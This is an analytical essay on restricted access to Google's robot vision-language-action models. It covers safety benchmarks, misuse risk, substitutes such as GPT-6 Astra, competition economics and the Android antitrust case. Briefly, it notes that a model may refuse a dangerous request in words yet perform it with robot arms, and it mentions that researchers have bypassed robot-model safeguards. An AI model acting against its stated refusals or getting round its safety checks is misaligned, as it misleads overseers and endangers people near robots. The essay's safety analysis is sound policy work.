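This result affects how much weight the ASIMOV scores deserve. If a model can refuse a dangerous request in writing and then carry it out with robot arms, a test of written answers will make the model look safer than it is. ASIMOV-Agentic is closer to real use because it tests what a planner does with its tools. Someone still needs to check whether its scores predict what happens on real robots, and a check by someone outside Google would be more convincing.

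The RoboHarm team was able to include Gemini 3.8 Flash without applying to a partner programme. The same would be true of ER 2, although neither study tested it. Public access makes independent testing possible, but someone still has to choose to run the test and pay for the robot.

### How much outsiders can check without the VLA

In fairness to Google, it has published safety tests that outsiders can use. ASIMOV-Jailbreak is open source, and ASIMOV-Agentic is available on Hugging Face under a licence that permits reuse, according to gmagazine. Anyone can inspect the questions, look for missing hazards and run the tests on the public ER 2. An outside researcher could probably use them to settle whether ER 2's jailbreak score is 82% or 73.5%, if Google's scoring method is clear enough to follow.

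Outsiders could also check some of the planner's performance. Utomo reports that in Google's tests, ER 2 scored 74.0% when directing a person who steered the robot remotely, 60.0% with a VLA on a real robot and 42.9% with a VLA in simulation. A laboratory could repeat the test with a human operator, or try another company's VLA to see whether the score drops.

However, a hosted model is only available for a limited time. Google retired ER 1.5 in April 2026 and scheduled ER 1.6 to shut down on 31 August, according to Utomo. After that date, nobody outside Google could check why ER 1.6 had followed safety instructions only 47.2% of the time, or whether the test had been unfair. With open weights, a researcher could keep the old model and run the same test years later.

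Retiring a model also complicates assessments of installations. If an integrator approved a robot with ER 1.6 as its planner, the factory would have to switch to ER 2 and check the system again, even though ER 2 scored better. Partners may be able to negotiate longer support, which could be a safety advantage of a private agreement.

No benchmark can replace the integrator's work. *ARC* makes this point about ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a model under set conditions but doesn't certify the whole system or determine what a robot may do at a particular site. The gap is real, but *ARC* proposes two further layers to fill it, which gives its authors a reason to stress the problem.

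Developers can also train on a public benchmark, which makes it a weaker test. A model might learn to recognise the style of ASIMOV's questions and do worse on an ordinary request in a kitchen. Independent testers can reduce this problem by keeping some of their tasks secret, but they would also need permission to run the restricted VLAs.

### Giving evaluators access without a public release

Google could let independent laboratories test a VLA without opening it to everyone. The Franka Duo would be a sensible robot to start with. Google could host the model and give each laboratory an account, so the weights would stay on Google's servers. Evaluators could first repeat the three published tests and then choose their own. They could run the robot behind fences, with conventional speed and force limits.

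This would answer the strongest safety objection to public access, that an unprepared customer might put the model on an unfamiliar robot, because Google would know every evaluator and every machine. Google would also avoid most of the support costs, since evaluators using a robot the model already controls wouldn't need help with post-training.

The agreement would have to protect the evaluators' independence. If Google could veto publication, readers would see only the results it approved. Evaluators would need the right to choose tasks and publish failures, and a guarantee that Google wouldn't change the model during the evaluation. They should report the number of attempts, every human intervention and every near miss along with the success rate. Google could reasonably ask for advance notice of a dangerous fault so that it could warn its partners before the details became public.

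Google would still have some influence if it picked the evaluators, because a laboratory that hoped for future access might soften its criticism. An outside body could instead choose them from applicants with the right robot and safety equipment. A small group of laboratories would also miss faults that hundreds of users might find, and they couldn't inspect the model's internal workings through a hosted service. To test version 2.5 on a humanoid, they would need time on Apptronik's robots as well as Google's permission.

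Google's trusted-tester programme may already include universities or other organisations capable of this work, but they also need to be able to publish what they find. If a tester reports a fault only to Google, Google can improve the model, but a factory comparing that model with GR00T 2 won't learn about the fault.

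## Does partner-only access slow the spread of robot capabilities?

A robot maker that Google turns away can download another company's VLA, connect its robot to a general-purpose language model, or write conventional software for the job. Partner-only access holds it back only if these alternatives are worse, slower or more expensive than the model it can't get.

The marginal effect of a release is the difference it makes compared with what people could do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) used this comparison to study deliberate misuse, asking how much risk open weights add to the existing risk from closed models and older technology, such as web search. The same comparison works for useful applications and for a developer's decision to withhold a model.

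### What an excluded team still needs

Suppose Google refuses to share its VLA with a start-up that wants a robot to sort machine parts. Even with the VLA, the start-up would need a robot, recordings of the task, and someone who could post-train the model and work out why the robot dropped parts. If the start-up has no robot yet, the refusal makes almost no difference to it.

A robot model's weights may be of little use without data to fine-tune them for a particular robot. In *GR00T N1.6*, the student robotics club ETHRC tested whether NVIDIA's open model could pick up a drinks can in simulation. The model failed all 20 attempts as published, but a version fine-tuned on recordings from the type of robot in the test succeeded all 20 times. This was one easy task, and the club suspected that the fine-tuned model had learned its training examples too narrowly.

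Google's restriction on its small model, On-Device 2, probably delays more teams than its restriction on the larger Gemini Robotics 2. Few teams own a humanoid like Apollo 2, so not having the robot is often the main obstacle to using Gemini Robotics 2 for whole-body control. Two-armed robots are much more common, and On-Device 2 needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new one, so many teams that own one may lack only the model's weights.

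### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer restricts a VLA for six months, excluding 100 teams that would have used it. Sixty switch to a substitute immediately and lose no time. The other 40 have no substitute and wait. Together, the 100 teams lose 240 (40 × 6) of their 600 team-months of work, or 40%.

The result changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Team-months lost, out of 600 |
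|---|---|
| 60 teams use an equally good substitute; 40 wait six months | 240 |
| As above, but 20 of the 40 have no robot and couldn't have started anyway | 120 |
| As in the first row, but a suitable open model appears after two months | 80 |
| As in the first row, but the substitute makes the 60 teams only 80% as productive | 312 |

The third row resembles the situation in late 2026, when NVIDIA planned to publish GR00T 2 in December. If that model suits most of the teams Google has turned away, Google's restriction will delay them much less after its release. The fourth row shows that a team can lose something even if it keeps working.

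If five of the 100 teams intend to do harm and are as likely as the others to find a substitute, three of them carry on and two wait. The restriction then delays harmless work by 228 team-months and harmful work by 12, a ratio of 19 to 1. That is also the ratio of harmless to harmful teams, so the restriction delays the average harmful team no more than the average harmless one.

The developer could then review the 40 waiting teams and admit 30 of them. If it chose at random, the total delay would fall to about 57 team-months for harmless work and three for harmful work, which is still a ratio of 19 to one. If it could recognise both harmful teams and refused them, it would delay harmful work by the full 12 team-months and harmless work by only 48, reducing the ratio to four to one.

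Selection therefore reduces misuse efficiently only if the developer can tell harmful teams from harmless ones. Physical Intelligence's question about hours of robot data identifies applicants who are ready to use the model, but a well-prepared team can still have bad intentions. Checking an applicant's owners, customers and workplace would be more useful. Harmful teams may also find substitutes more easily than the example assumes, because they can ignore a licence that limits a model to research.

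A delay can be worthwhile even if it affects everyone. Six months might be enough for the developer to fix a dangerous fault, or for a standards body to finish its rules for walking robots. If nobody uses the time this way, the delay mainly makes useful work start later.

### Are restricted VLAs better than open ones?

How many teams can switch to open models depends on how good those models are, and the evidence on that is poor. Google reported a 74.2% success rate for Gemini Robotics 2 at general pick-and-place on a pair of Franka arms. NVIDIA reported 71% for GR00T 2 on new tasks after one demonstration of each. These figures aren't directly comparable because the companies used different tasks, and NVIDIA had picked ones that its model could learn well.

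It's unclear whether teams outside Google's programme are working with a worse model. Google DeepMind calls On-Device 2 "state-of-the-art" in its model card, but the card reports results comparing it only with its predecessor. RoboArena's first round of blind comparisons didn't include a Gemini VLA. A fair test would run a restricted model and an open one on the same robot, with the same recordings for post-training and the same number of attempts. Google and NVIDIA's separate results can't substitute for that test.

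### General-purpose models that control robots

Excluded teams can also use general-purpose language models as a substitute, an option that barely existed when Google first restricted its VLAs. Language models have planned work for robots since 2022, when Google's SayCan system broke jobs like cleaning up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag, but other software had to produce the movements. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of language models controlling several robots, some simulated and one real. On LIBERO, a common test with a robot arm, the best general-purpose model succeeded 5.5% of the time, against 86% for a specialised VLA, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

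OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months later. Although OpenAI built it as a general-purpose model, Astra can use camera images to specify the positions a gripper should move through. When Robocurve, an independent evaluator, tested it on putting a block in a bowl, Astra succeeded 95% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 had succeeded 5% of the time.

The most widely reported result comes from three NVIDIA researchers, Yang, Khetan and Zhang. The references in *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (2026) list their study as *Astranomy: An empirical study of GPT-6 Astra as a native robot policy*. They tested Astra on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 pick-and-place tasks in simulated home-like scenes. Astra received instructions in its prompt but no extra training on robot data.

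The researchers found that Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time as an agent in a continuous session of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and 66.3% of the time with a simpler set-up that they call a direct policy. *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports these figures and explains that the 51% usually cited for comparison, the score of the best robot-specific model, comes from the benchmark's leaderboard. In NVIDIA's own runs, the robot models Cosmos3-Nano-Policy and π0.5 scored 36.8% and 28.0%.

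All of this happened in simulation. *RoboLab* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that its results correlate with tests on real robots, which is a good reason to take them seriously. But the paper came out five months before Astra, and its evidence for the correlation comes from robot-specific models, which respond in a fraction of a second. The correlation may not hold for a model that needs many seconds to choose a movement.

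The software around the model also matters, because NVIDIA's two set-ups of the same model were 8.5 percentage points apart. A start-up connecting Astra to its robot for the first time shouldn't expect the higher figure. A separate evaluation, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), describes Astra's success on RoboLab as moderate and notes that the benchmark gives it no training demonstrations.

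Success also depends on the kind of task. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) compares Astra with 40 robot-specific models on RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark. Astra came first overall, and a model called DM0.5 came second.

| RoboDojo category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
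| "Open" tasks | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra came first because of its results on generalisation and "open" tasks, but DM0.5 did better in three of the five categories. Astra's ranking would be of little use to a team whose robot has to fit a plug into a socket. The memory result may also depend on the test. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts (92.1%) on RoboMME, a benchmark for tasks that require memory, while the best leaderboard entry scored 60.8%.

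*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that Astra reached 81.9% on RoboDojo when given recorded demonstrations to study and ten times the normal number of steps. Most of the gain came from the extra steps, which gave it time to notice a failed grasp and try again. Failed attempts in simulation do no damage, but in the paper's tests with eight real robot set-ups, mechanical limits, safety and the need to act in time made it hard to raise the success rate by allowing longer attempts. Astra was good at grasping objects on a table and struggled with soft objects and precise contact.

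### Slow and expensive, but improving

In NVIDIA's study, the direct policy took 18.56 seconds on average for each decision, while the robot-specific models took milliseconds. Each successful task cost about $1.96 with the direct policy, while the more successful agent used 30.9 million tokens (the pieces of text and images a model processes) and cost about $36.40.

Walking is harder still. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by the robotics company Galbot, found that 30 seconds of movement took 250 calls to the model at almost 40 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours in total. The researchers had to pause the simulated physics during each call, which is impossible with a real humanoid, so a real one would have fallen over during the first call.

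Better software can remove some of this delay without a new model. Robocurve gave Astra tools to adjust the robot's speed and send several commands at once, then tested it on real robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the success rate rose from five out of ten to ten out of ten. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four, and the average cost of AI processing from $164.34 to $12.72 per attempt. Four minutes is still far too long for a production line, but researchers may accept it.

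Newer models also perform better. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released a test on 25 November 2026 in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100 with a simulated Unitree humanoid, compared with 46.1 for the original GPT-6 Astra. A separate controller kept the robot balanced. All nine models tested could steer it through a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine, and they put a total of only five dishes in the rack in 90 dishwasher trials.

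An excluded team can use Astra to plan and correct the work and an open VLA such as π0.5 to produce the fast movements. Galbot's combination of the two succeeded 48% of the time on part of RoboDojo. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also reports that success improves when Astra checks and adjusts the VLA's proposed movements, though frequent checks are expensive.

Understanding Robots predicts that developers will also use Astra to create simulated environments and training data. Speed matters less for this work because nobody has to wait beside the robot. If Astra can complete a task slowly a few hundred times, a team could use the recordings to train a small, fast model of its own. That would weaken Google's restriction even where Astra could never control the robot directly.

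The team would still have to do some preparation. In 30 simulated trials described in *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), Astra finished 57.4% faster when it received a full description of the robot's body and cameras, and 68.6% faster when it received images with matching records of earlier movements. Robot makers usually have the description already, but the images and movement records take time to collect. In *VICTR* (2026), a pilot with real arms, Astra wrote its own program to send commands to the robot and stop it when necessary. The researchers concluded that robot-specific models were still better at physical execution.

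### OpenAI's reorganisation

In November 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded its separate robotics team (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). The researchers joined the company's main research team, and the hardware and applied-robotics staff moved to its Applied organisation. At the start of the year, OpenAI's researchers had expected to build robot AI on Sora, its video generator. The company said it changed course because general models such as Astra had turned out to work on robots directly.

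If OpenAI is right, a future general-purpose model could give any paying customer much of what Google now reserves for partners. But OpenAI's decision is weak evidence that this will happen, because the company was also under pressure to cut costs after a reported operating loss of $10.9 billion in one quarter. Shao notes that it had already dropped Sora to free up computing power. OpenAI still plans a humanoid of its own, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to show publicly in 2027.

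Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks OpenAI no longer sees robotics as a special problem. He still expects robots to need small, specialised models on board, because large language models are slow and depend on a constant connection, according to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026). Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who runs the start-up Walden Robotics, said robotics companies already have machines working in factories, which give them data that AI laboratories lack. Tedrake has a commercial interest in this argument, but Shi's point about speed agrees with the measurements.

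General-purpose models are therefore good substitutes for only some users. A laboratory that wants an arm to tidy a bench can use Astra today if delays are acceptable. A company whose robot works around people, walks on two legs or loses its network connection still needs a fast local model, so Google's restrictions affect it more. Any team that relies on Astra also depends on OpenAI, which can change the price or close the team's account.

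### Misuse and what a contract can prevent

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' method for judging the risk of misuse. An assessor specifies the threat, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, presents evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to disinformation, cyberattacks and other kinds of misuse, and found that most earlier studies hadn't clearly assessed the added risk.

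Someone can already put a weapon on a remote-controlled robot without a VLA, so the risk from armed robots that use a VLA has to be compared with that. A VLA would add more risk if it let one person run many robots, or kept a robot working after the radio link failed, than if the attacker had only one robot and could stay within range. A VLA's ordinary skills also give little warning of misuse, because a robot carries a box the same way whatever is inside.

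In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, Unitree, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics signed an open letter against weaponising general-purpose robots. They promised not to arm their own robots or help others to do so, and to review customers' intended uses when possible. The pledge was voluntary and covered only its signatories.

In May 2024 Chinese state television showed robot dogs with rifles on their backs at a joint exercise with Cambodia. Press reports linked the machines to Unitree, which has said that it doesn't sell to the military. Both could be true, because when a manufacturer sells robots to the public, an army can buy them from a reseller.

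A partner contract can go further than this pledge. It can forbid weapons, name the robots and sites where the partner may use the VLA, ban resale, and require the partner to keep records and allow inspections. If the partner breaks the contract, the developer can sue, and if it hosts the model, it can also cut off access the same day. Google hasn't published its agreements, so it's unclear whether they contain any of these terms.

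A licence for open weights can contain the same ban, but malicious users can ignore it, as Kapoor and colleagues point out. Some open licences, such as Apache 2.0, which covers Physical Intelligence's openpi, don't prohibit military use.

Contracts work best against companies with a reputation and assets to lose. Boston Dynamics would risk its relationship with Google and its standing with customers if it armed Atlas in breach of an agreement, while a small firm set up to obtain the model for someone else would risk much less. The developer also has to find out about the breach, and a robot maker may sell its machines to hundreds of customers the developer has never met. The contract must therefore require the partner to impose the same terms on its buyers and check that they comply.

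Built-in safeguards can't replace these checks, because researchers have bypassed safeguards on robot models in tests (Li, Yin and colleagues, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, 2026).

### When the VLA runs on the partner's robot

Google loses some control once a partner has a VLA on its own machine. If Google hosted the VLA, it could check each instruction with a reasoning model before returning any movements, and the customer couldn't skip the check. For On-Device 2, Google DeepMind only recommends such a check, so testers can run the VLA without it.

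A restricted local copy therefore shares two of the properties that Kapoor and colleagues associate with open weights. The user can run the model without sending data to the developer, and the developer can't see by default what the robot is doing. With a restricted copy, however, the developer knows who received it and has a contract with them.

A developer could try to keep more control by encrypting the weights or making the software stop unless it contacts a server every few weeks. But Google DeepMind designed On-Device 2 for robots that may have no internet connection. A short deadline could shut down a robot in a remote place because its network had failed, while a deadline of several months would let a dishonest tester use the model unsupervised for that long. The developer would also have to make sure that a robot holding something heavy didn't stop suddenly when its permission ran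 out.

Leaks become more likely as the number of copies grows. Suppose 50 companies hold a local copy and each has a 1% chance of leaking it each year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, in the first year and about 78% over three years. The 1% is a guess, and one careless company could add more risk than the other 49 combined. A single leak can be enough to spread the model, because users can keep passing the file on after the developer has closed the original source. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA language model, released in 2023, as evidence that limits on who may hold a model's weights are hard to enforce.

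On-Device 2 needs a few hours of training to control an unfamiliar robot, while an older VLA might have needed weeks of work. This makes the model attractive to testers, but it would also make a leaked copy more useful. In Google's own tests, the model succeeded about half the time on the cheap SO101 arm, so someone who obtained the file would still need recordings and some skill, but not an expensive robot.

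A leak would matter less if an equally good open model already existed, so the case for restricting a local VLA is strongest while it can do something important that open models can't. Google could check this by testing On-Device 2 and the best open VLAs on the same robot arms, and repeating the comparison whenever a new open model came out.

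## What partner-only access does to competition

A robot maker that licenses a VLA can compete with a company like Tesla without training its own AI model. But a supplier that picks its customers also influences which robot makers succeed, and it may learn from the recordings they send.

### How model suppliers help newcomers

TechSpot reports that more than a dozen US companies are developing humanoids, and that industry trackers count roughly 200 in China. Few of these companies can probably afford both an AI laboratory and a factory.

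Unitree's cheap G1 humanoid is the usual example of what wider access can do. Understanding Robots links access to good hardware with an "explosion" of software start-ups, and suggests that access to good models could now do the same for robot makers. AI also improved in the same years, so cheap hardware was not the only cause of the software boom.

Unitree sold the G1 to anyone who could pay, so its example is better evidence for public access than for partner schemes. A model shared with 100 chosen companies lowers the cost of entry only for those companies.

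Competition also depends on the number of suppliers. Physical Intelligence and Generalist have waitlists, Dream Labs has an API for fixed two-armed robots, and NVIDIA and Xiaomi publish weights. Sam Padilla, a robotics entrepreneur, told Understanding Robots that the new APIs would lead to "faster development and faster deployments". With several suppliers to choose from, even a robot maker that Google accepts can threaten to switch if the terms get worse.

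A robot maker's threat to switch models is credible only if it can afford to do so. It would have to post-train another model, repeat its safety tests and perhaps rewrite the software that connects the model to the motors. It could at least reuse any recordings it had kept.

Easier entry doesn't guarantee good profits. Understanding Robots suggests that widely available models may eventually turn robot hardware into a commodity. If every two-armed robot can run the same VLA equally well, customers will buy the cheapest robot, and the company that owns the VLA may earn more than any company that builds the arms.

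### When refusing a rival pays

A supplier that only sells models normally wants every robot maker as a customer. If it also owns part of a robot maker, it may not want to supply that company's competitors, because their customers might then switch to the company it partly owns.

Suppose the supplier earns a licence margin *r* on each robot that uses its model. It refuses one robot maker, and a share *d* of that company's sales moves to the affiliated maker. On each of these sales the supplier still earns *r*, and it also gets its ownership share *s* of the affiliated maker's margin, *m*. On the rest of the refused company's sales it earns nothing. Refusal therefore pays if

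d(sm + r) > r

The left side is the supplier's average gain for each sale the refused company would have made, and the right side is the licence margin the supplier gives up.

In a hypothetical example, a model supplier earns $2,000 on each licence, its affiliated robot maker earns $10,000 on each robot, and 30% of a rival's sales move to the affiliated maker if the supplier refuses the rival a licence. For each sale the rival would have made, a supplier with a 10% stake in the affiliated maker gives up $2,000 and gains 0.3 × ($1,000 + $2,000) = $900, so refusing loses money. If the supplier owns the whole company, it gains 0.3 × ($10,000 + $2,000) = $3,600, so refusing is profitable. The break-even stake is about 47%.

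| Stake | Share of sales that moves | Licence margin given up | Gain from refusing | Does refusal pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | $2,000 | $900 | No |
| 100% | 30% | $2,000 | $3,600 | Yes |
| 10% | 70% | $2,000 | $2,100 | Yes, barely |
| 10% | 30% | $400 | $420 | Yes, barely |
| 100% | 10% | $2,000 | $1,200 | No |

If the refused company can download a good open model, as in the last row, it keeps most of its customers, and even a supplier that owns a robot maker outright gains little by refusing access.

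Free access has the opposite effect. A supplier that charges nothing loses no licence income when it refuses a company, so in theory even a tiny stake in a robot maker is enough to make refusal profitable. Physical Intelligence reportedly wasn't charging its partners in October 2026, and Google hasn't disclosed whether its partners pay. If supporting a free customer costs more than it brings in, a supplier has a reason to turn companies away even if it has no stake in a robot maker.

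The formula leaves out the value of data. Suppose each robot, whoever makes it, also sends the supplier recordings worth $2,500. By refusing, the supplier then loses $4,500 per sale and gains 0.3 × ($10,000 + $4,500) = $4,350, so refusing is no longer profitable even with full ownership. A supplier that badly needs recordings should be less willing to refuse any company with working robots.

It also leaves out what happens later. A refused company may build its own VLA and sell it to others, while one that gets access may never learn to build one. Once that company's robots and engineers depend on the supplier's model, the supplier can raise the price. Other customers may also see a refusal as a warning and look for a second supplier. But refusal may have a benefit too, because a weaker competitor may let the affiliated maker charge more for every robot it sells.

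Finally, the formula treats access as all or nothing. A supplier could grant the competitor a licence but deliver each new version six months late, or answer the competitor's engineers last. It would keep most of the licence income while sending some customers to its affiliate. Outsiders would find this harder to detect than a refusal, since a busy support team can also cause late updates.

### Google's stake in Apptronik

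Google has invested in Apptronik. The dates below come from Apptronik's *Press Releases*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 March 2024 | Apptronik announces work with NVIDIA's Project GR00T |
| 19 December 2024 | Partnership with Google DeepMind |
| 13 February 2025 | $350 million funding round, co-led by B Capital and Capital Factory; Google takes part |
| 18 March 2025 | Round grows to $403 million; Mercedes-Benz is among the investors |
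| 11 February 2026 | Round reaches more than $935 million in total; Google and Mercedes-Benz invest again |

The total includes $520 million of new money and the amount raised in 2025, which Apptronik (2026) later gave as $415 million. The new round valued the company at more than $5.5 billion, about three times its value a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Humanoid Firm Apptronik Triples Valuation to Over $5.5 Billion* (2026).

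The size of Google's stake isn't public, but these figures give a rough upper limit. If both valuations include the money raised, investors in the 2026 round bought about 9% of Apptronik. Those in the 2025 round bought about 23%, which the later round would have diluted to about 20%. Together they would hold roughly 30%, and Google is one of more than a dozen of these investors. Unless Google also got shares some other way, its stake is well below the 47% in the invented example.

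A stake of that size probably gives Google little reason to protect Apptronik's current sales by refusing licences to its competitors, as long as Google earns something from those licences. The sales are also small. The logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 Apollo robots over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). At the invented margin of $10,000 each, Apptronik would earn $10 million from the whole plan, of which a 10% shareholder's share would be $1 million. GXO will actually pay for the robots as a service, so Apptronik's earnings will depend on how long the robots stay in use.

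If humanoid robots become common, an early lead in recordings and customers could be worth far more than the first few thousand sales. Apptronik has built hundreds of Apollo 2 robots but planned to keep running pilots through 2026 and start larger deployments from 2027, according to Republic World's *Google-Backed Apptronik Opens 'Robot Park' to Train Humanoid Robots for Real-World Jobs*.

Google's incentives would also change if it made robots itself, because it would keep the whole margin. It hired Aaron Saunders, formerly Boston Dynamics' chief technology officer, as vice president of hardware engineering, according to The Hans India's *DeepMind and Boston Dynamics Join Forces* (2026). The hire alone is weak evidence that Google plans to make robots, since a company that writes software for other people's robots also needs hardware experts, and Hassabis's Android comparison implies many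 manufacturers. OpenAI is closer to making its own robots, as it plans a humanoid while also selling access to Astra, which robot makers can use.

### Are the partnerships exclusive?

Sacra's *Google Shadow Robotics Partnership* makes the doubtful claim that Apptronik's Apollo is the "exclusive humanoid platform" for Gemini Robotics. Sacra also credits Google with leading Apptronik's February 2025 funding round, whereas Apptronik names B Capital and Capital Factory as the leaders. In January 2026, Google DeepMind agreed to develop models for Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid, so if Apptronik ever had exclusive rights, they had ended or narrowed by then.

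Boston Dynamics (2026) doesn't mention exclusivity on either side in its announcement of that agreement. Apptronik and Boston Dynamics both want to sell humanoids to factories, and both began with the car industry. Google has invested in Apptronik but is also supplying its direct competitor, which is the best public evidence that Google isn't using its models to protect Apptronik.

Google could still favour one partner in smaller ways, such as by publishing good results for that partner's robot, which help it win customers. The eleven task success rates Google published in July 2026 came from Apptronik's Apollo 2 and a pair of Franka arms, and none came from Boston Dynamics' Atlas. *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model* (Dotson, 2026) also gives Apollo 2 and the Franka Duo as its two examples of robots that Gemini Robotics 2.5 controls. But Atlas may be missing only because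 Apptronik's partnership with Google is about a year older than Boston Dynamics'.

A partnership can also be exclusive in practice without an exclusivity clause. The Hans India reports that customers had booked every Atlas planned for 2026 by January, and that the first fleets were going to Google DeepMind and to Hyundai, Boston Dynamics' majority owner. Another AI developer that wanted to train a VLA on Atlas would have had trouble getting a robot that year.

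Some evidence suggests that partners work with more than one supplier. Apptronik worked with NVIDIA's Project GR00T nine months before its agreement with Google. In March 2025, after that agreement, it used NVIDIA's Omniverse software to simulate fleets of Apollo robots for Mercedes-Benz. But Omniverse simulates factories rather than controlling a robot's hands, so this doesn't show that Apptronik still uses a VLA that competes with Google's.

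### What Google learns from its partners

Apptronik runs Robot Park, a facility of nearly 90,000 square feet in Austin, Texas, where Apollo 2 robots generate data by practising tasks from logistics, manufacturing and retail. Similar data is collected at Google DeepMind and at customers such as Mercedes-Benz and GXO. Some of the data comes from people steering the robots and some from robots working on their own. The recordings help train Gemini Robotics, according to Apptronik's *Welcome to Robot Park* (2026). Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, called this "a continuous learning loop".

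TechSpot reports that Boston Dynamics' robots will also supply data. If Google trains one shared model on all the data, a recording of Apollo sorting parts for Mercedes-Benz could make Atlas better at sorting parts for Hyundai. Apptronik would then be helping a competitor, though it would benefit from Boston Dynamics' recordings in return. Google may instead keep each partner's data separate or use it only after a delay, and only the contracts would show which approach it takes.

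Shared training also strengthens the supplier's position over time. If five robot makers each record 1,000 hours of training data, the supplier can train on all 5,000. A maker that leaves to build its own VLA takes at most its own 1,000 hours, a fifth of the total, and less if the contract restricts their use. The supplier's advantage is smaller than these totals suggest, because recordings from one robot body may help another only a little.

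A robot maker can protect itself with a contract that lets it keep ownership of its recordings, limits their use in models for named competitors, and requires the supplier to return the adapted checkpoint or delete the data when the partnership ends. Removing what a trained model has learned is much harder than deleting the data, so the limits have to apply before training starts. A start-up with no other good supplier may have to accept worse terms than Boston Dynamics could negotiate.

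Recordings also reveal business information. A supplier that works with many robot makers can see which jobs customers want, which robot hands keep failing, and which new machine a partner is about to launch. That would be useful if the supplier later invested in a partner or built its own robot.

### What happened with Android

Google has already had a long legal dispute over how it licensed software to hardware makers. In 2018 the European Commission fined it €4.34 billion for the conditions it attached to Android, which ran on about 80% of smart mobile devices, according to the Commission's *Antitrust* (2018).

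Anyone could modify the Android code that Google published, but that code didn't include the Play Store, Google's app store. Phone makers told the Commission that the Play Store was a "must-have", and to get it they had to accept Google's terms. The table shows the terms the Commission objected to and what similar terms might look like for robots. The robot examples are hypothetical, and there is no evidence that Google's robot contracts contain such terms.

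| Android condition | Hypothetical robot equivalent |
|---|---|
| To license the Play Store, a maker had to pre-install Google Search and the Chrome browser | To license the VLA, a maker must also use Google's reasoning model |
| A maker that pre-installed Google's apps could not sell any device running an unapproved version of Android | A maker that licenses the VLA may not sell any robot that runs a rival VLA |
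| Some makers and phone networks received payments if they pre-installed no rival search app | A maker gets a discount if it uses only Google's models |

Pre-installation mattered because people tend to keep using the apps that come with a new phone. In 2016, more than 95% of searches on Android devices with Google Search pre-installed went through Google, compared with less than 25% on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. The ban on unapproved versions of Android also stopped several large manufacturers from selling devices with Amazon's version, Fire OS.

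In September 2022 the EU's General Court upheld most of the decision. It annulled the part about payments for pre-installing only Google Search across a range of devices, and set the fine at €4.125 billion. On 2 July 2026 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, dismissed Google's appeal (*Google Android*, 2026). The judges held that the Commission didn't always have to work out what would have happened without the agreements, and that it didn't have to prove that the terms could shut out a competitor as efficient as Google.

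Google argued that free, open-source Android had led to cheaper phones and more competition with Apple, according to the Associated Press' *Top EU court dismisses Google appeal of $4.5 billion antitrust fine* (2026). The Financial Express' *Europe’s top court upholds Google’s €4.1 billion antitrust fine* reports that Google said after the ruling that it had changed its agreements in 2018 to comply. The benefits Google cited may be real, but the Commission objected to the conditions on the parts that Google kept closed, not to the open-source model itself.

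A company can publish one part of a system and still control competition through another. In Google's robot software, Gemma and the reasoning model are public, but companies need Google's approval to use the VLAs.

However, the comparison with Android fails in important ways. The Commission's case depended on Google being dominant, with over 95% of the worldwide market, excluding China, for phone operating systems that other makers could license. Nothing suggests that any developer of robot models has a similar share. In the phone case, users also attracted app developers, whose apps attracted more users, which made it hard for a new system to catch up. Robots have no equivalent of the Play Store yet, although a large shared collection of recordings could have a similar effect.

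Google's reason for giving Android away doesn't apply to robot models either. Free phone software brought people to Google Search, which earned money from advertising. Factory robots don't show people adverts, so Google will probably have to earn money from its robot models through licences, cloud services or stakes in robot makers.

Most importantly, Google offered Android widely with conditions attached, but it withholds its VLAs from most companies. An unfair condition and a refusal to supply can raise different legal questions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026) sets out that the EU treaty article behind the case does list treating customers unequally as an example of abuse, if it puts some of them at a competitive disadvantage. But that rule applies only to dominant companies, so a start-up on Google's waitlist would first have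 to show that Google is dominant.

Safety could give Google a better defence for restricting robot makers than it had for restricting phone makers. Google told the European Commission that it had to control versions of Android to prevent the system from fragmenting. The Commission replied that Google could set technical requirements for devices with its own apps without blocking other devices. Under the same reasoning, a supplier could demand safety tests for every robot that uses its VLA, but couldn't justify banning the robot's maker from selling another robot with NVIDIA's model.

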